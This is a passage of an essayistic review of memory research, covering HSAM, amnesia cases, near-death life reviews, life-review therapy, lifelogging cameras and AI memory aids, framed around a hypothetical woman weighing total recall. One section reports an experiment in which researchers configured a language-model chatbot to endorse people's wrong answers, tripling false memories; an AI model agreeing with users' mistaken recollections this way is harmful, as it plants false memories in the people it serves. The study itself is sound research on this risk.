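People with HSAM are a better test of whether remembering too many days damages general thinking, and they mostly think as well as other people. Talbot and colleagues' review found that their intelligence was generally in the normal range, with BB in about the top tenth. It also found no reliable difference between them and controls in language, creativity or critical thinking. AJ did badly on a card-sorting test that requires people to notice when a rule has changed, but other people with HSAM did normally on similar tests. As a group, they score lower on tolerance of ambiguity.

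They also condense their memories less than most people. In the 2016 study, incidental details made up about 16 percentage points more of their recall after a month than of the controls', who relied more on the gist. Yet DT earns his living by deciding what belongs in a story. So neither Shereshevsky nor HSAM gives much support to the argument from forgetting.

### Living without episodes

If remembering events from our lives makes us who we are, people who can no longer remember them should lose their identities. Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., crashed his motorcycle in Ontario in 1981, when he was 30. Afterwards he could not remember any event from his life. He knew that his brother had died in an accident, but could not remember being told. He still knew where he had gone to school and could still play chess.

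The psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. to rate his own personality. K.C.'s ratings were consistent from one occasion to another and agreed fairly well with his mother's ratings of him. The crash had changed his personality, and K.C. described himself as he was after it. So he had apparently learned what he was like without being able to remember anything he had done since the crash.

The philosopher Carl Craver has used K.C.'s case to challenge the idea that people with amnesia live in a permanent present. In 2012 Donna Kwan, Craver and colleagues offered K.C. choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. He valued the later sums much as other people did, although he could not imagine himself spending the money and gave no reason for choosing to wait. In 2014 Craver and colleagues argued more generally that people with episodic amnesia can understand that they have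 a past and a future, and take the future into account, without being able to picture either.

K.C.'s case is strong evidence against the claim that we need episodic memories to know our own character or to make choices about our future. It is weaker evidence against the claim that we need them for narrative identity, because he knew some facts about his life but could not have said what it was like to hear that his brother was dead, or explained how that changed him. A strict follower of Locke would have to say that the person who bought the motorcycle ceased to exist in 1981. That is hard to believe, since K.C. went home to the same parents and knew whose son he was.

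Other people with amnesia also keep much of their personality or sense of self. National Geographic's *He remembers nothing. She remembers everything* sets AJ beside EP, an old man with profound amnesia who is friendly, gracious and quick to laugh. Rathbone, Moulin and Conway (2009), in *Autobiographical memory and amnesia*, studied PJM, who had lost her episodic memories of an 18-month period but still had a coherent and continuous sense of herself. They asked her to complete sentences beginning "I am" and to give memories connected with each answer. They argue that factual knowledge about her life helped keep this sense of self coherent. Her case shows that a life story can survive a gap, but because she had lost only a small part of her past, it doesn't show whether one can survive without any episodic memories.

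Someone who thinks the self depends on episodic memory could reply that all these people remembered normally for years before they lost the ability. They might have built a self from remembered episodes and kept it after the episodes were gone. K.C.'s knowledge of his changed personality counts against this, but someone who had never relived the past would be a better test.

In 2015, Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three healthy adults who said that, as far as they could tell, they had never been able to relive events from their own lives. All three had jobs and no history of brain injury, and they did well on most ordinary memory tests. Palombo and colleagues named the condition severely deficient autobiographical memory. Someone with it may know that she went to her brother's wedding, who was there and that she enjoyed it, but she knows these facts in much the same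 way she knows about her grandparents' weddings.

If these people describe their memories correctly, a person can grow up, form attachments, hold down a job and know who she is without ever having relived her past. The claim that episodic memory makes the self would then not hold for everyone. It could still be true that most people use remembered episodes to form a sense of self, while a few rely on facts. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from only three people and it is hard to establish what remembering feels like to someone else. Someone who has never had a vivid memory may also underrate the memories she has, because she has nothing to compare them with.

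This makes the offer less urgent for Gillian. She does not need sixty years of memories to be somebody, or to be the woman her daughter knows. If she wants them, it has to be for some other reason, such as finding out about the letter or seeing Keith again.

### Episodes that feel like someone else's

R.B., the engineer whose memories lacked "ownership" after his accident, had nearly the opposite problem from K.C. He could say where he had lived, who his friends were and what he had enjoyed, and he could picture particular scenes, such as being at the beach with his family as a child. But he told Klein and Nichols that picturing them was like looking at a photograph of someone else's holiday.

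He knew that the boy on the beach was himself, much as Gillian knows that she had measles. But he had lost the feeling that normally comes with remembering and makes such knowledge unnecessary. Klein and Nichols take this to mean that the content of an episodic memory and the sense that it is one's own depend on different processes, so an injury can remove one and leave the other.

If they are right, R.B.'s case suggests that a person can remember episodes without feeling that they were part of his life. K.C.'s case suggests that a person can have much of a self without remembering episodes at all. The two cases are not exact opposites, because R.B. kept his sense of who he was in the present but did not feel connected to the years before his accident.

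People with depersonalisation, a condition in which they feel detached from their own minds or bodies, also sometimes say that their memories seem to belong to someone else. R.B. may have had a general numbness of this kind, rather than damage to some part of memory that marks events as his own. On either explanation, his memories were accurate but did not feel like his, and the same might happen to Gillian.

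### Having it for life and getting it in an afternoon

None of the 20 studies in Talbot and colleagues' review set out to measure how people with HSAM tell their life stories, or whether they feel more continuous with their past than other people do. Eight describe one person each, and three of the others seem to have used the same eight people. So researchers still largely have to infer how HSAM affects narrative identity from individuals such as AJ and TL.

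These people have also had this kind of memory since they were young. HSAM usually appears in late childhood, and Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists had never seen this extremely rare memory condition in a child* that researchers have now measured it in a thirteen-year-old boy. According to The Psychologist, Rebecca Sharrock, an Australian woman with HSAM, thought such recall was normal before researchers tested her. TL seems to have added to her rooms as events required them. If people with HSAM cope well, it may be because they have had decades to learn how, or because their personalities developed along with their memories.

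Gillian would have no such preparation. Nobody has ever acquired HSAM at 60, let alone in a single afternoon. Over sixty years she has forgotten most of her life, and her habits, her friendships and her account of the letter all developed around what she still remembered.

The sudden changes researchers have studied in these patients came from injuries. K.C. lost his memories of past events all at once and never got them back. R.B.'s case is more like Gillian's in one respect, because he had to live with many accurate memories that took months to feel like his own, although he had remembered most of them all his life.

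## Reports of a life seen again in moments, and trials of guided life review

People with HSAM have had years to get used to their memories, but some people who have come close to death say their whole life came back to them within minutes or seconds. Psychologists call this a life review experience, and it is the closest thing people report to the afternoon offered to Gillian.

### Beaufort's two minutes

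One of the best-known accounts comes from Francis Beaufort, the naval officer who later devised the Beaufort wind scale. According to The Irish Times' *Panoramic visions of a drowning man*, he was a 17-year-old midshipman in 1791 when he fell from a dinghy into Portsmouth harbour. He could not swim. (Other sources date the accident to 1790 or 1795.)

In a letter written years later, Beaufort describes how he stopped struggling and became calm. He thought first about the accident and how his father would take the news. His thoughts then went back through his last cruise, an earlier one, a shipwreck, his school and his boyhood, until his "whole life seemed placed before me in a kind of panoramic view". As he saw each act again, he judged it right or wrong, and he remembered trivial things he had long forgotten. He was certain his rescuers pulled him out in less than two minutes.

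Reliving 17 years of waking life in two minutes would take a speed-up of about three million times, far beyond what nerve cells could manage. So Beaufort may have seen a great deal, but he can't have relived all of it. The trifling memories don't show that the review was complete either. Penfield also inferred completeness from his patients' trivial scenes, and Neisser's objection to that inference applies here too.

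Beaufort wrote the letter because a doctor friend found the experience remarkable. Beaufort himself found it less remarkable, since two or three other people who had nearly drowned had told him much the same. Their stories may have confirmed his, or may have helped shape it.

In the 1970s Russell Noyes and the psychologist Roy Kletti collected such reports more systematically. They followed the example of Albert Heim, a Swiss geologist who survived a fall in the Alps and compared his experience with those of more than 20 other survivors, mostly climbers. Noyes contacted members of the American Alpine Club and skydivers, and searched public health records for others, according to The Psychologist. Of 205 people who had faced mortal danger, 60 (29%) described something like a life review, so most people who nearly die do not have one. The true rate could be lower still if people with a dramatic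 story were readier to reply.

### Seven accounts and a questionnaire

In *The life review experience*, Katz, Saadon-Grosman and Arzy (2016) analysed seven accounts in detail, four from interviews of about an hour and a half each and three from online videos. All seven people had the review during a near-death experience, a state that some people report after coming close to death and that may include deep peace, a bright light or a sense of leaving the body.

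| Feature of the review | What the seven people described |
|---|---|
| Order | Chronological (2), one memory leading to related ones (2), no particular order (3) |
| Timing | Everything at the same time (4), like a film (2), a series of separate images (1), a mixture (2) |
| Period covered | The whole life (3), only parts of it (2) |
| Future | Also saw events that had not yet happened (2) |
| Point of view | Watched from outside, at least partly (5) |

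Some people's reports fit more than one category, and not everyone mentioned every feature. This variety alone makes it hard to treat the life review as a single process that plays a record from start to finish.

Those who said that everything came at once had trouble explaining what they meant. One said the review could equally be counted as one event or as more than 10,000. Another described images moving "so fast I couldn't see them but I knew it was my life". One person clearly remembered only one part, an evening with family on a deck by a lake. If Gillian's afternoon were like this, she might be convinced afterwards that she had seen everything but be able to describe only one Sunday lunch.

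Katz and colleagues then turned the features of these accounts into 34 statements about ordinary remembering, including one about feeling that many memories are coming back at once. They recruited 264 people through social media, with an average age of 31, who rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The average total was 118.4 out of 204, or about 3.5 per statement, the midpoint of the scale. Thirteen participants who had experienced a life review averaged 136.9, or about 4 per statement.

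The totals formed a bell curve, which Katz and colleagues take as a sign that the life review is an extreme form of something present in everyone's memory. That may be true, but the curve is weak evidence for it, because adding up 34 answers tends to produce a bell curve whatever the questions are about. Several of the statements also describe ordinary things, such as choosing which memories to recall or feeling anxious about the future, so a middling score doesn't mean that someone has experienced a milder form of life review.

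Two of the statements, that recalling memories "changes my life perspective" and that it "turns me into a different person", are close to the question about Gillian. Katz and colleagues report that déjà vu, regret and pleasant feelings were the most common features in both the questionnaire and the interviews, and that changes of personality were among the less common. Yet everyone they interviewed described a change of perspective, especially on the people close to them. So those who had been through a full review mostly said that they saw their lives differently, and seldom that they had become someone else. The questionnaire adds little to this because it asks about everyday remembering, which few people would expect to turn them into a different person.

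### How often it happens

Estimates of how many near-death experiences include the return of memories range from 13% to 50%, according to *Life Reviews in Near-Death Experiences and in Theosophy* (Tassell-Matamua, Savinainen and Greyson, 2024). The lowest estimate comes from one of the better-designed studies, *Near-death experience in survivors of cardiac arrest* (van Lommel, van Wees and colleagues, 2001). This Dutch study questioned 344 patients soon after doctors had resuscitated them, instead of waiting for people with a story to come forward. Sixty-two had had a near-death experience, and eight of those reported a life review, which is 13% of the near-death experiences and about 2% of the patients.

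The range is wide partly because researchers count different things. Cassol, Pétré and colleagues (2018) found life events in eight of the 34 accounts they examined in *Qualitative thematic analysis of the phenomenology of near-death experiences*. Five of these people had reviewed their lives and only two had relived them. Gillian has been offered the chance to relive hers, so most of the reported cases involve less than she would experience.

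Researchers cannot ethically bring people close to death to test whether they see their lives again, and drugs do not seem to be a good substitute. The psychedelic DMT can produce some features of a near-death experience, but in *An encounter with death*, which compares the two, something like a life review appeared in only 6% of the DMT interviews, all with the same participant.

### Whether everything really comes back

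In *Compressed Life Review*, Nourkova (2020) found a safer way to produce at least the feeling of seeing one's life again. She asked 20 people in Moscow to choose eight memories that showed what kind of person they were and give each a two-word title. Each person practised recalling the memories from their titles and recorded each title over and over for 30 seconds. Nourkova then played them all eight recordings at once. She also played them eight neutral phrases in the same way.

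Ten of the 20 reported something like a life review while listening to their own titles, and none did while listening to the neutral phrases. One felt like an astronaut looking down from space at their life instead of the Earth. Another had a pleasant sense that precious fragments of their life were all present together.

Nourkova, however, required only one feature to count someone as having had the experience, and she included one person who mentioned only dizziness, trembling and a strong desire for activity. Eye movements are somewhat stronger evidence. The ten who reported the experience rested their eyes on about 44 points a minute during their own titles, compared with 86 during the neutral phrases, while the other ten showed no such difference. People's eyes had also moved less when they recalled a single memory, so the ten were probably remembering something.

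Nourkova concludes that a life review is an illusion of total recall, which arises when a few memories central to the self become partly accessible at the same time. Her experiment suggests that eight memories can be enough to make someone feel that all their memories are there, so Gillian could not tell from the feeling alone whether her recall had been full. The experiment does not show that Beaufort's life review arose this way.

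The accounts also contain things that nobody could have remembered. Tassell-Matamua and colleagues quote someone who relived an incident from the point of view of an aunt, Gay, with her thoughts and her humiliation. Another person felt the effect of every past deed on the weather, the soil and the trees. A guess at an aunt's feelings may be correct, and may greatly help the person who makes it, but it is not a memory. If Gillian saw Keith's last visit through his eyes, she would not even have a quasi-memory in Shoemaker's sense, because nothing would connect her experience to his. For events that did happen, these studies record what people said they saw, and the researchers did not check it against diaries or photographs.

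No one timed a review, either. One participant in Katz and colleagues' study thought it had taken less than a minute, and another guessed 20 to 30 minutes, then 15 to 20. One of Tassell-Matamua and colleagues' examples seemed to last several hours. Fear is known to distort judgements of duration. In 2007 Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net. The volunteers judged their own falls to have lasted about a third longer than other people's, but while falling they still could not read numbers that flickered too fast for them to read on the ground. They seem to have remembered the fall as longer without their vision speeding up during it.

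People might also embellish their accounts over the years. Greyson (2007), in *Consistency of near-death experience accounts over two decades*, tested this with 72 people who in the 1980s had filled in a standard questionnaire about their near-death experience. When they repeated it about twenty years later, their accounts had not become more elaborate, and if anything, the pleasant features had faded slightly. This is good evidence against steady embellishment, but it cannot rule out changes before the first questionnaire, which many participants in such studies complete years after the event. Also, only one of the 16 questions is about a life review, and someone could answer it the same way twice even if they would describe quite different scenes each time.

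### What changes afterwards

Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist who has studied near-death experiences for 45 years, says that a third of the people he studied changed their occupation as a result of the experience, and three quarters reported a marked change in lifestyle or activities (*A Doctor’s Surprising Findings on Near-Death Experiences*, The Saturday Evening Post, 2021). People who have had these experiences commonly say that they care less about possessions and status, feel more compassion and are less afraid of dying.

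Some of this might come from who takes part. Pehlivanova (2025), in *Support needs after a near death experience*, reports that a survey of 100 researchers and 100 people who had had near-death experiences found that the two groups agreed on a definition under which such experiences generally have "profound after-effects". Someone whose life went on as before may be less likely to think she had one, or to write to a researcher about it.

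Follow-up studies avoid part of this problem. van Lommel and colleagues re-interviewed survivors of cardiac arrest after two and eight years. Those who had had a near-death experience were less afraid of death than matched patients who had not, and their fear kept declining. By the eighth year, though, the patients without such an experience had also become more self-assured and more socially aware. Fewer than forty people were left in the comparison by then. Other researchers asked 45 people close to the participants about the changes, and most confirmed them, which is useful because a person's own report of having become kinder is not very good evidence of kindness. However, Greyson found in 1994 that people who had had near-death experiences were no more satisfied with life than others.

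It is harder to say whether the life review causes these changes. Coming close to death could make anyone reconsider their priorities. But in a 1980 study by Kenneth Ring, 80% of people who had a near-death experience became less afraid of death, compared with 29% of those who came close to death without one. Something in the experience probably matters, unless the people who have one already differ from those who don't.

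In *Which near-death experience features are associated with reduced fear of death*, Pehlivanova, Carroll and Greyson (2022) found that, among 198 people, those who reported a life review tended to fear death less. The correlation was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in fear between people. Only meeting a mystical being had a stronger link. On a second scale, which measured anxiety about death in 349 people, the correlation with life review was close to zero (0.03). Pehlivanova and colleagues had no measurements from before the experience and do not claim to have found a cause.

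One experiment gives the review a little more support. In 2004 Philip Cozzolino and colleagues asked people to imagine dying and to look back over their lives. Those who cared most about money and possessions became less greedy, whereas similar people became greedier when the researchers only reminded them of death. Looking back may have caused the difference, but the exercise also had people imagine their own death in more detail than the reminder did, and a change measured in a laboratory may not last.

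The French philosopher Victor Egger proposed in the 1890s that the thought of imminent death triggers a life review, according to *Panoramic Memory, Affect, and Sensations of Detachment in the Dying*. The medical records of 58 patients in *Features of "near-death experience"* (1990) fit this fairly well. Of these patients, 28 would have died without treatment and 30 had been in no danger, though most of the 30 believed they were dying. The two groups described closely similar experiences.

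Believing that one is about to die can't be enough to bring on a life review, however. Beaufort was later shot at close range in a night attack and fainted, thinking that he was dying, but he had no experience like the earlier one. When David Rosen interviewed people who had survived jumping from bridges in San Francisco, none of them described a life review either. Surprise may also be necessary, as some researchers have suggested. Gillian would come by appointment and expect to be home for supper, so there would be neither danger nor surprise, and any change that depends on them might not happen to her.

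### Guided life review

Life-review therapy is a slower way of going back over a life, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. In 1963 the psychiatrist Robert Butler argued that old people naturally look back over their lives, and that doing so with help could bring them some peace. A nurse or psychologist typically meets someone for an hour a week over six to eight weeks and asks about each stage of life in turn, including conflicts and losses.

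In a Spanish trial published in 2004, Juan Pedro Serrano and colleagues randomly assigned 43 older people with symptoms of depression to guided life review or to no extra treatment. The treated group had four weekly sessions, on childhood, adolescence, adult life and life as a whole, in which they were asked to recall particular events. Afterwards they had fewer symptoms, felt less hopeless, were more satisfied with their lives and recalled more specific events than the comparison group.

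In the largest trial described here, conducted in the Netherlands, Jojanneke Korte and colleagues (2012) assigned 202 people aged 55 or over with moderate symptoms of depression either to eight weeks of group life review or to their usual care. At the end of the eight weeks, the life-review groups were doing better by 0.60 standard deviations, which means that their average member was doing better than about 73% of those receiving usual care. Three months later, the difference was still 0.50 standard deviations.

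Reviewers who pooled 24 studies of depression also found an advantage for life review. But the programmes differed greatly in length, content, format and results, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one programme. A comparison with usual care can't separate the effect of remembering from that of a sympathetic listener and several weeks of company.

Another Dutch trial, by Gerben Westerhof and colleagues (2010), came closer to measuring self-understanding. The 171 participants, who had symptoms of depression, either took a life-review course or watched a 20-minute film about growing older. They completed unfinished sentences about themselves and their lives, and the researchers scored the answers for how much positive or negative meaning they expressed. People who took the course came to express more positive meaning, which helped to account statistically for the improvement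 in their depression. The scores reflect how people felt about their lives, not whether they understood them correctly, so a participant who found a comforting but false explanation for an old decision would have scored well.

### Practice in recalling particular events

Memory specificity training targets the trouble that people with depression have in recalling specific events. In a group, participants practise responding to cue words with events that happened on one particular day, in as much detail as they can. Filip Raes and colleagues first tried it in 2009 with ten women in hospital.

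That first trial had no comparison group. Hamid Neshat-Doost and colleagues (2013) added one in a study of 23 depressed Afghan refugees in Iran, all adolescents who had lost their fathers. Twelve received five weekly training sessions, and two months later they were less depressed than the other eleven. Tom Barry and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2019 and found that training made memories considerably more specific and reduced depression somewhat, but that these advantages over the comparison groups had faded by the later follow-ups.

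This supports the idea that being able to recall particular episodes can help people who have trouble doing so. Participants benefited from practising with a few dozen episodes, so the result doesn't suggest that people need to recall all of them. It is also unclear whether Gillian would benefit, since she isn't depressed and can describe particular days without difficulty.

These treatments are much slower than full recall, which may be part of why they help. If Gillian joined an eight-week course and described sixty particular days, she would cover one day for every year of her life. She would choose most of the days herself, she could stop when she came to Keith's last visit, and she would have a week to think before the next session. Someone would be there to ask what she made of it, whereas in the chair the next day of her life would begin before anyone could ask.

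A course would be less useful for finding out about the letter. Talking about the year she was 19 might bring back more of that year than she expects, but a group leader would have no way of knowing when her father first fell ill. If she said she had stayed at home for his sake, the group might simply help her feel better about it.

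## What recording devices do to memory

A dated recording from that year could show Gillian when her father first fell ill, which a life-review group could not tell her. Engineers were already imagining ways to record nearly everything in a person's life before she was born. Enough people have since worn cameras and microphones for researchers to test how the recordings affect memory.

### From the memex to SenseCam

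In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the "memex", an imaginary desk that would store its owner's books, papers and letters on microfilm and find any of them quickly. He also imagined a camera a little larger than a walnut, worn on the forehead.

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, came closer than almost anyone to recording his whole life. In 1998 he began digitising all his documents with the help of full-time assistants, and in 2001 he started a project called MyLifeBits to make the collection searchable. In a 2009 book, he and Jim Gemmell predicted "total recall" for everyone, but by 2016 Bell had stopped recording his own life.

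Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge built SenseCam, a camera that hung around the neck. It took a picture whenever its sensors detected movement or a change in light or temperature, which came to several hundred pictures a day.

Few people outside the laboratories wanted record-everything systems, and Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues describe their uptake as generally disappointing in *Socio-technical lifelogging*. Abigail Sellen, who had worked on SenseCam, and Steve Whittaker argued in 2010 that enthusiasts were confusing capturing an experience with remembering it. A photograph of Gillian having lunch with friends records the scene but not her experience of it. The photograph might help her remember the lunch, or she might only infer from it that she was there.

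People also seldom look at what they have saved. Daniela Petrelli and Whittaker asked people with large digital collections to choose the objects in their homes that held memories for them, and less than 2% of the chosen objects were digital. There is no consistent evidence that people search their files more when search tools improve.

Kalnikaite and Whittaker found that people did not rely on an accurate recording of a conversation if they felt they could remember it unaided. Gillian has felt sure about the letter for forty years, so even with a complete archive she might never have thought to check.

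### Reviewing a record

SenseCam's most striking results come from people with damaged memories. Mrs B had a severe memory impairment after limbic encephalitis, inflammation of brain areas important for memory. She wore the camera, loaded the pictures onto a computer and watched them at speed, like a film. *The use of a wearable camera, SenseCam, as a pictorial diary* (Berry et al., 2007) reports that she could recall about 80% of recent events after viewing the pictures. She still remembered them 11 months later, after three months without seeing the pictures. With a written diary, she remembered about 49% of an event, and nothing after a month without reading it.

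In *The Neural Basis of Effective Memory Therapy in a Patient*, Berry, Hampshire and colleagues compared how well a patient, Mrs B, remembered two events of similar importance to her. She reviewed both equally often, one in pictures and the other in a diary. She still remembered the event in pictures after four and a half weeks, but her memory of the diary event was no better than chance after three and a half.

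Pictures contain more detail than a diary, so Mrs B may partly have been remembering the pictures. Causal theories of memory would count that as relearning. But *The Use of a Wearable Camera, SenseCam, as a Pictorial Diary* (Berry, Browne and colleagues, 2006) quotes a patient's view that the images bring memories "flooding back", which sounds more like the images cueing memories the brain had kept. *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life* (Browne, Berry and colleagues) reports that reviewing pictures also worked better than a diary for another patient.

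Controlled trials are rare. *Usefulness of Wearable Cameras as a Tool to Enhance Chronic Disease Self-Management*, a 2019 review, found only one randomised trial. The trial had 16 participants with brain injuries and tested whether the cameras' pictures added anything to a course in managing goals.

People with ordinary memories seem to benefit for a shorter time. In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) found that SenseCam pictures helped people both to remember past events and to know about them, but the two effects changed differently over time. Within three months, the pictures became much less able to bring back the experience itself.

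HippoCamera, a phone app from the University of Toronto, records far less and requires more effort from its user. She describes an event aloud for eight seconds and films it for 24. The app speeds up the film threefold to match the length of the description, and later replays up to five clips in a session. In one experiment, 22 older adults used it for two weeks, and in another, 12 used it for ten weeks. The researchers did not replay some of the clips before the memory test. According to the University of Toronto's *Smartphone app designed by U of T researchers can significantly improve memory*, participants recalled over 50% more details of the replayed events than of the others, and still remembered them better after three months without the clips.

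Participants had described and filmed both sets of events in the same way, so the difference must come from the replaying, about eight times per clip. In that respect the app is more a way to rehearse memories than to store them.

Most of the advantage of replaying events seems to disappear eventually. Hong, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the longevity of real-world memory following a smartphone intervention*, retested 13 users three and a half to six years later on 20 events they had replayed and 20 that the app had only recorded. They found no reliable difference in how many events people remembered, how strongly they recollected them, or how often they could identify a detail that the clip did not show. Replayed events felt slightly easier to bring to mind. With 13 people, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit.

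All the filmed events also felt closer and more accessible than events from the participants' old calendars. But only four people took part in that comparison, and it was uneven because they got a film with their own voice on it for each filmed event and just a date for each calendar event.

In the most recent HippoCamera study, *Improving autobiographical episodic memory, quality of life, and sense of self*, Chang, Hong and Barense (2026) gave G.F., a 79-year-old man with early dementia, the app for 11 weeks. He recalled an average of 7.28 details of events he had replayed and 5.42 of those he had not, excluding anything visible in the clips. His score on a questionnaire about his view of himself rose from 124 to 144 out of 150. He gave 17 answers to "Who am I?", up from 14, and said he was "getting back to a piece of myself".

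Recalling two extra details per event seems a small cause for such a large change in how he felt. G.F. also had regular calls with a researcher during a pandemic that had isolated him, and he enjoyed showing the app to his neighbours. The study had no comparison period in which he had this company without the replays. His answers to "Who am I?" also became more abstract, which is more typical of people with Alzheimer's disease than of healthy people. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme as a whole lifted his confidence than that remembering more of these events restored his sense of who he was.

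### What taking a photograph does

Recording something can affect how well people remember it. In a 2014 study, Linda Henkel took students around an art museum and asked them to photograph some objects and only look at others. The next day they remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details about them, than of those they had only looked at. In a second experiment, this impairment disappeared when students zoomed in on one part of an object. They remembered the parts outside the frame just as well as the parts inside it.

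One explanation for why people remember less of what they photograph is that they rely on the photographs instead of their own memory. Julia Soares and Benjamin Storm tested this in 2018 by having participants delete some of their photographs immediately, so that they could not count on seeing them again. Participants still had worse memory of what they had photographed, which suggests that using the camera distracted them.

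Alixandra Barasch and colleagues found a different pattern in 2017, when they let visitors choose what to photograph in an exhibition with an audio guide. Visitors with cameras later recognised more of the objects than visitors without, but remembered less of what the guide had said. Choosing what to photograph apparently drew their attention towards what they could see and away from what they could hear.

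These results do not apply directly to total recording. A camera that works by itself gives its owner nothing to aim or choose, so it should neither distract her, as in Henkel's study, nor sharpen her attention, as in Barasch's. Experiments lasting an afternoon also can't show whether people become less attentive to their lives after years of knowing that everything is recorded.

### How replaying some scenes weakens others

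Recalling one thing can make related things harder to recall. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork demonstrated it in 1994 with a simple procedure:

1. Participants study pairs of words from several categories, such as fruit and orange, fruit and banana, or drink and whisky.
2. They practise recalling some of the words from some of the categories. For example, they see "fruit" and "or", and have to complete "orange". They do not practise "banana", or any of the drinks.
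3. After a delay, they see the name of each category and try to recall all its words.

Participants recalled about 74% of the words they had practised, such as orange. They recalled about 49% of the words from categories they had not practised at all, such as whisky, but only about 38% of the unpractised words from categories they had practised, such as banana. Practising orange must therefore have made banana harder to recall.

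Psychologists disagree about why. The word "fruit" brings both orange and banana to mind. One theory is that the brain has to suppress banana to retrieve orange, which weakens the memory of banana. Another is that the memory of orange becomes so strong that it comes to mind first and blocks banana.

The effect also occurs with real places and photographs. In *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018), participants toured a campus and were given different objects to remember at each location. They then practised with photographs of half the objects from half the locations, trying to name each object and recall a comment that had gone with it. When later given only the names of the locations, they recalled more of the practised objects, but fewer of the other objects from those locations than of objects from locations they had not reviewed.

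Suppose Gillian had filmed the year she was 19, and a device replays the scenes she marks as important. (HippoCamera favours recent events and those its user has rated as significant.) She marks the hospital visits and the evenings behind the counter. Every few days the device prompts her to remember that autumn above the shop, and she recalls helping her father. She did not mark the evening she sat in the kitchen dreading playing in front of strangers, and each session makes it a little harder to recall. That evening is still in the archive, but to find it Gillian would have to remember that there was something to look for. Selective recall could therefore strengthen her story about the letter by weakening her memory of the evidence against it.

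It is uncertain how large this effect would be, and no experiment has tested years of replays. In the word experiment, practice lowered recall of related words by about 11 percentage points. In 2004, Amanda Barnier and colleagues found the effect in people's memories of their own lives. It has lasted a week in some experiments but disappeared within a day in others. It tends to be weaker when people look at material again without trying to recall anything, and when they have linked the items in their minds. Gillian's memories of that autumn are probably linked quite closely.

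Retrieval-induced forgetting also complicates the HippoCamera results. Researchers compared memory for events that participants replayed with memory for events they didn't, so some of the 50% advantage could come from memory for the unreplayed events getting worse. Testing this would require comparing unreplayed events that resemble the replayed ones with unreplayed events that don't.

Full recall would avoid this problem if it really included everything, because no related episodes would go unpractised. A procedure that gave Gillian 25 seconds from every month would still leave some unpractised.

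### Edited pictures and agreeable chatbots

A device can also add false memories. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and colleagues showed 20 adults a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon, among genuine pictures from their childhood. None of the adults had been in a balloon. After three interviews over one to two weeks, half of the adults remembered at least part of the flight.

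Genuine photographs can also encourage false memories. Stephen Lindsay and colleagues (2004) asked 45 students to try to remember three events from primary school, one of which had not happened. They gave about half the students the real class photograph from the year in question. Roughly two thirds of those with the photograph came to report a false memory, compared with about a quarter of the others. The photograph probably supplied faces and clothes that helped students imagine a convincing scene. An accurate archive combined with a wrong suggestion might also give Gillian a false memory.

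AI has made it easy to alter photographs. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people photographs and, after a break, showed them either the same ones or versions altered by AI. Some saw the altered versions as stills, and others saw AI-generated videos made from them. Those who saw videos of altered pictures formed about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in them. A phone that animates old family photographs does something technically similar, though its maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

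Conversation may distort memory at least as much. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Pataranutaporn, Elizabeth Loftus and others, 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Most then answered questions about it, five of them misleading, through a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that ran on a large language model and endorsed their wrong answers. A control group was not asked these questions. The language-model chatbot misled people on 36% of the misleading questions, producing over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The number of false memories it produced was about the same a week later.

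The researchers had set up this chatbot to agree with mistakes, so the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people. It does show the danger of an assistant that tends to agree. If Gillian asked one, "Wasn't Dad already ill when I wrote to the college?", a warm confirmation and a few plausible details could give her a memory of something that never happened. These experiments mostly concerned other people's pictures and a stranger's crime. People may be harder to mislead about turning points in their own lives, although the balloon flight would not have been a minor event.

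### How current memory aids answer questions

SenseCam users had to look through the pictures themselves, but users of current systems can ask questions. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone and browser system of the same name that records speech with consent, transcribes it and works out who said what. The system then extracts items such as names, appointments and the places where people put things, and links each one to the conversation it came from. When the user asks a question, it searches for the same words, similar meanings, connected people and places, and recent items. It is supposed to answer only from what it finds, show the source, and decline to answer if it finds no support.

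If it works, this design deals directly with the agreeable chatbot. Ten people with memory difficulties tried it, and direct questions usually brought up the right record, but Jawaid and colleagues have not yet measured how often its answers are correct or how often it refuses to answer when it should. They did measure the transcription, which got 5.7% of words wrong in clear read speech and 12.3% with harder speakers and recordings. Nearly all the errors were wrong words rather than missing ones, so a bad transcript can still read fluently, even if "the thirtieth" has become "the thirteenth".

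Other systems store what the user sees. *Gaze Archive* (Ren and Lu, 2025) uses smart glasses that track the wearer's eyes. When she wants to keep something, she taps a ring twice, and the system stores a detailed description of what she was looking at and a brief one of the rest. *StateScribe* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone system that tells blind people what has changed since they last visited a place, such as a shop that has closed. Over 11 visits with 291 changes, the system scored 83.1% on a measure that penalises both missed changes and false alarms, compared with 40.1% for an AI model watching live video. Keeping track of a place is easier than keeping track of a life in one respect, because the system can compare the present view with an old one.

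The best available figures for conversations are in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They tested four memory systems on a simulated year of one person's conversations, and on a week based on recordings of real people. The systems had to answer each question using only what had happened up to that point. The table compares two of the systems on the simulated year, both running on the language model qwen-plus.

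| Type of question | System that keeps the full text | System that keeps only extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 44% | 17% |
| A detail of one event | 79% | 37% |
| Several events together | 38% | 12% |
| When something happened | 37% | 15% |
| All questions | 50% | 20% |

The best system answered 75% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Summarising reduced accuracy because the summary left out details needed to answer later questions. Schechtman thinks people become who they are by condensing their experience, but a machine that condensed a life in this way would keep a poor record of it.

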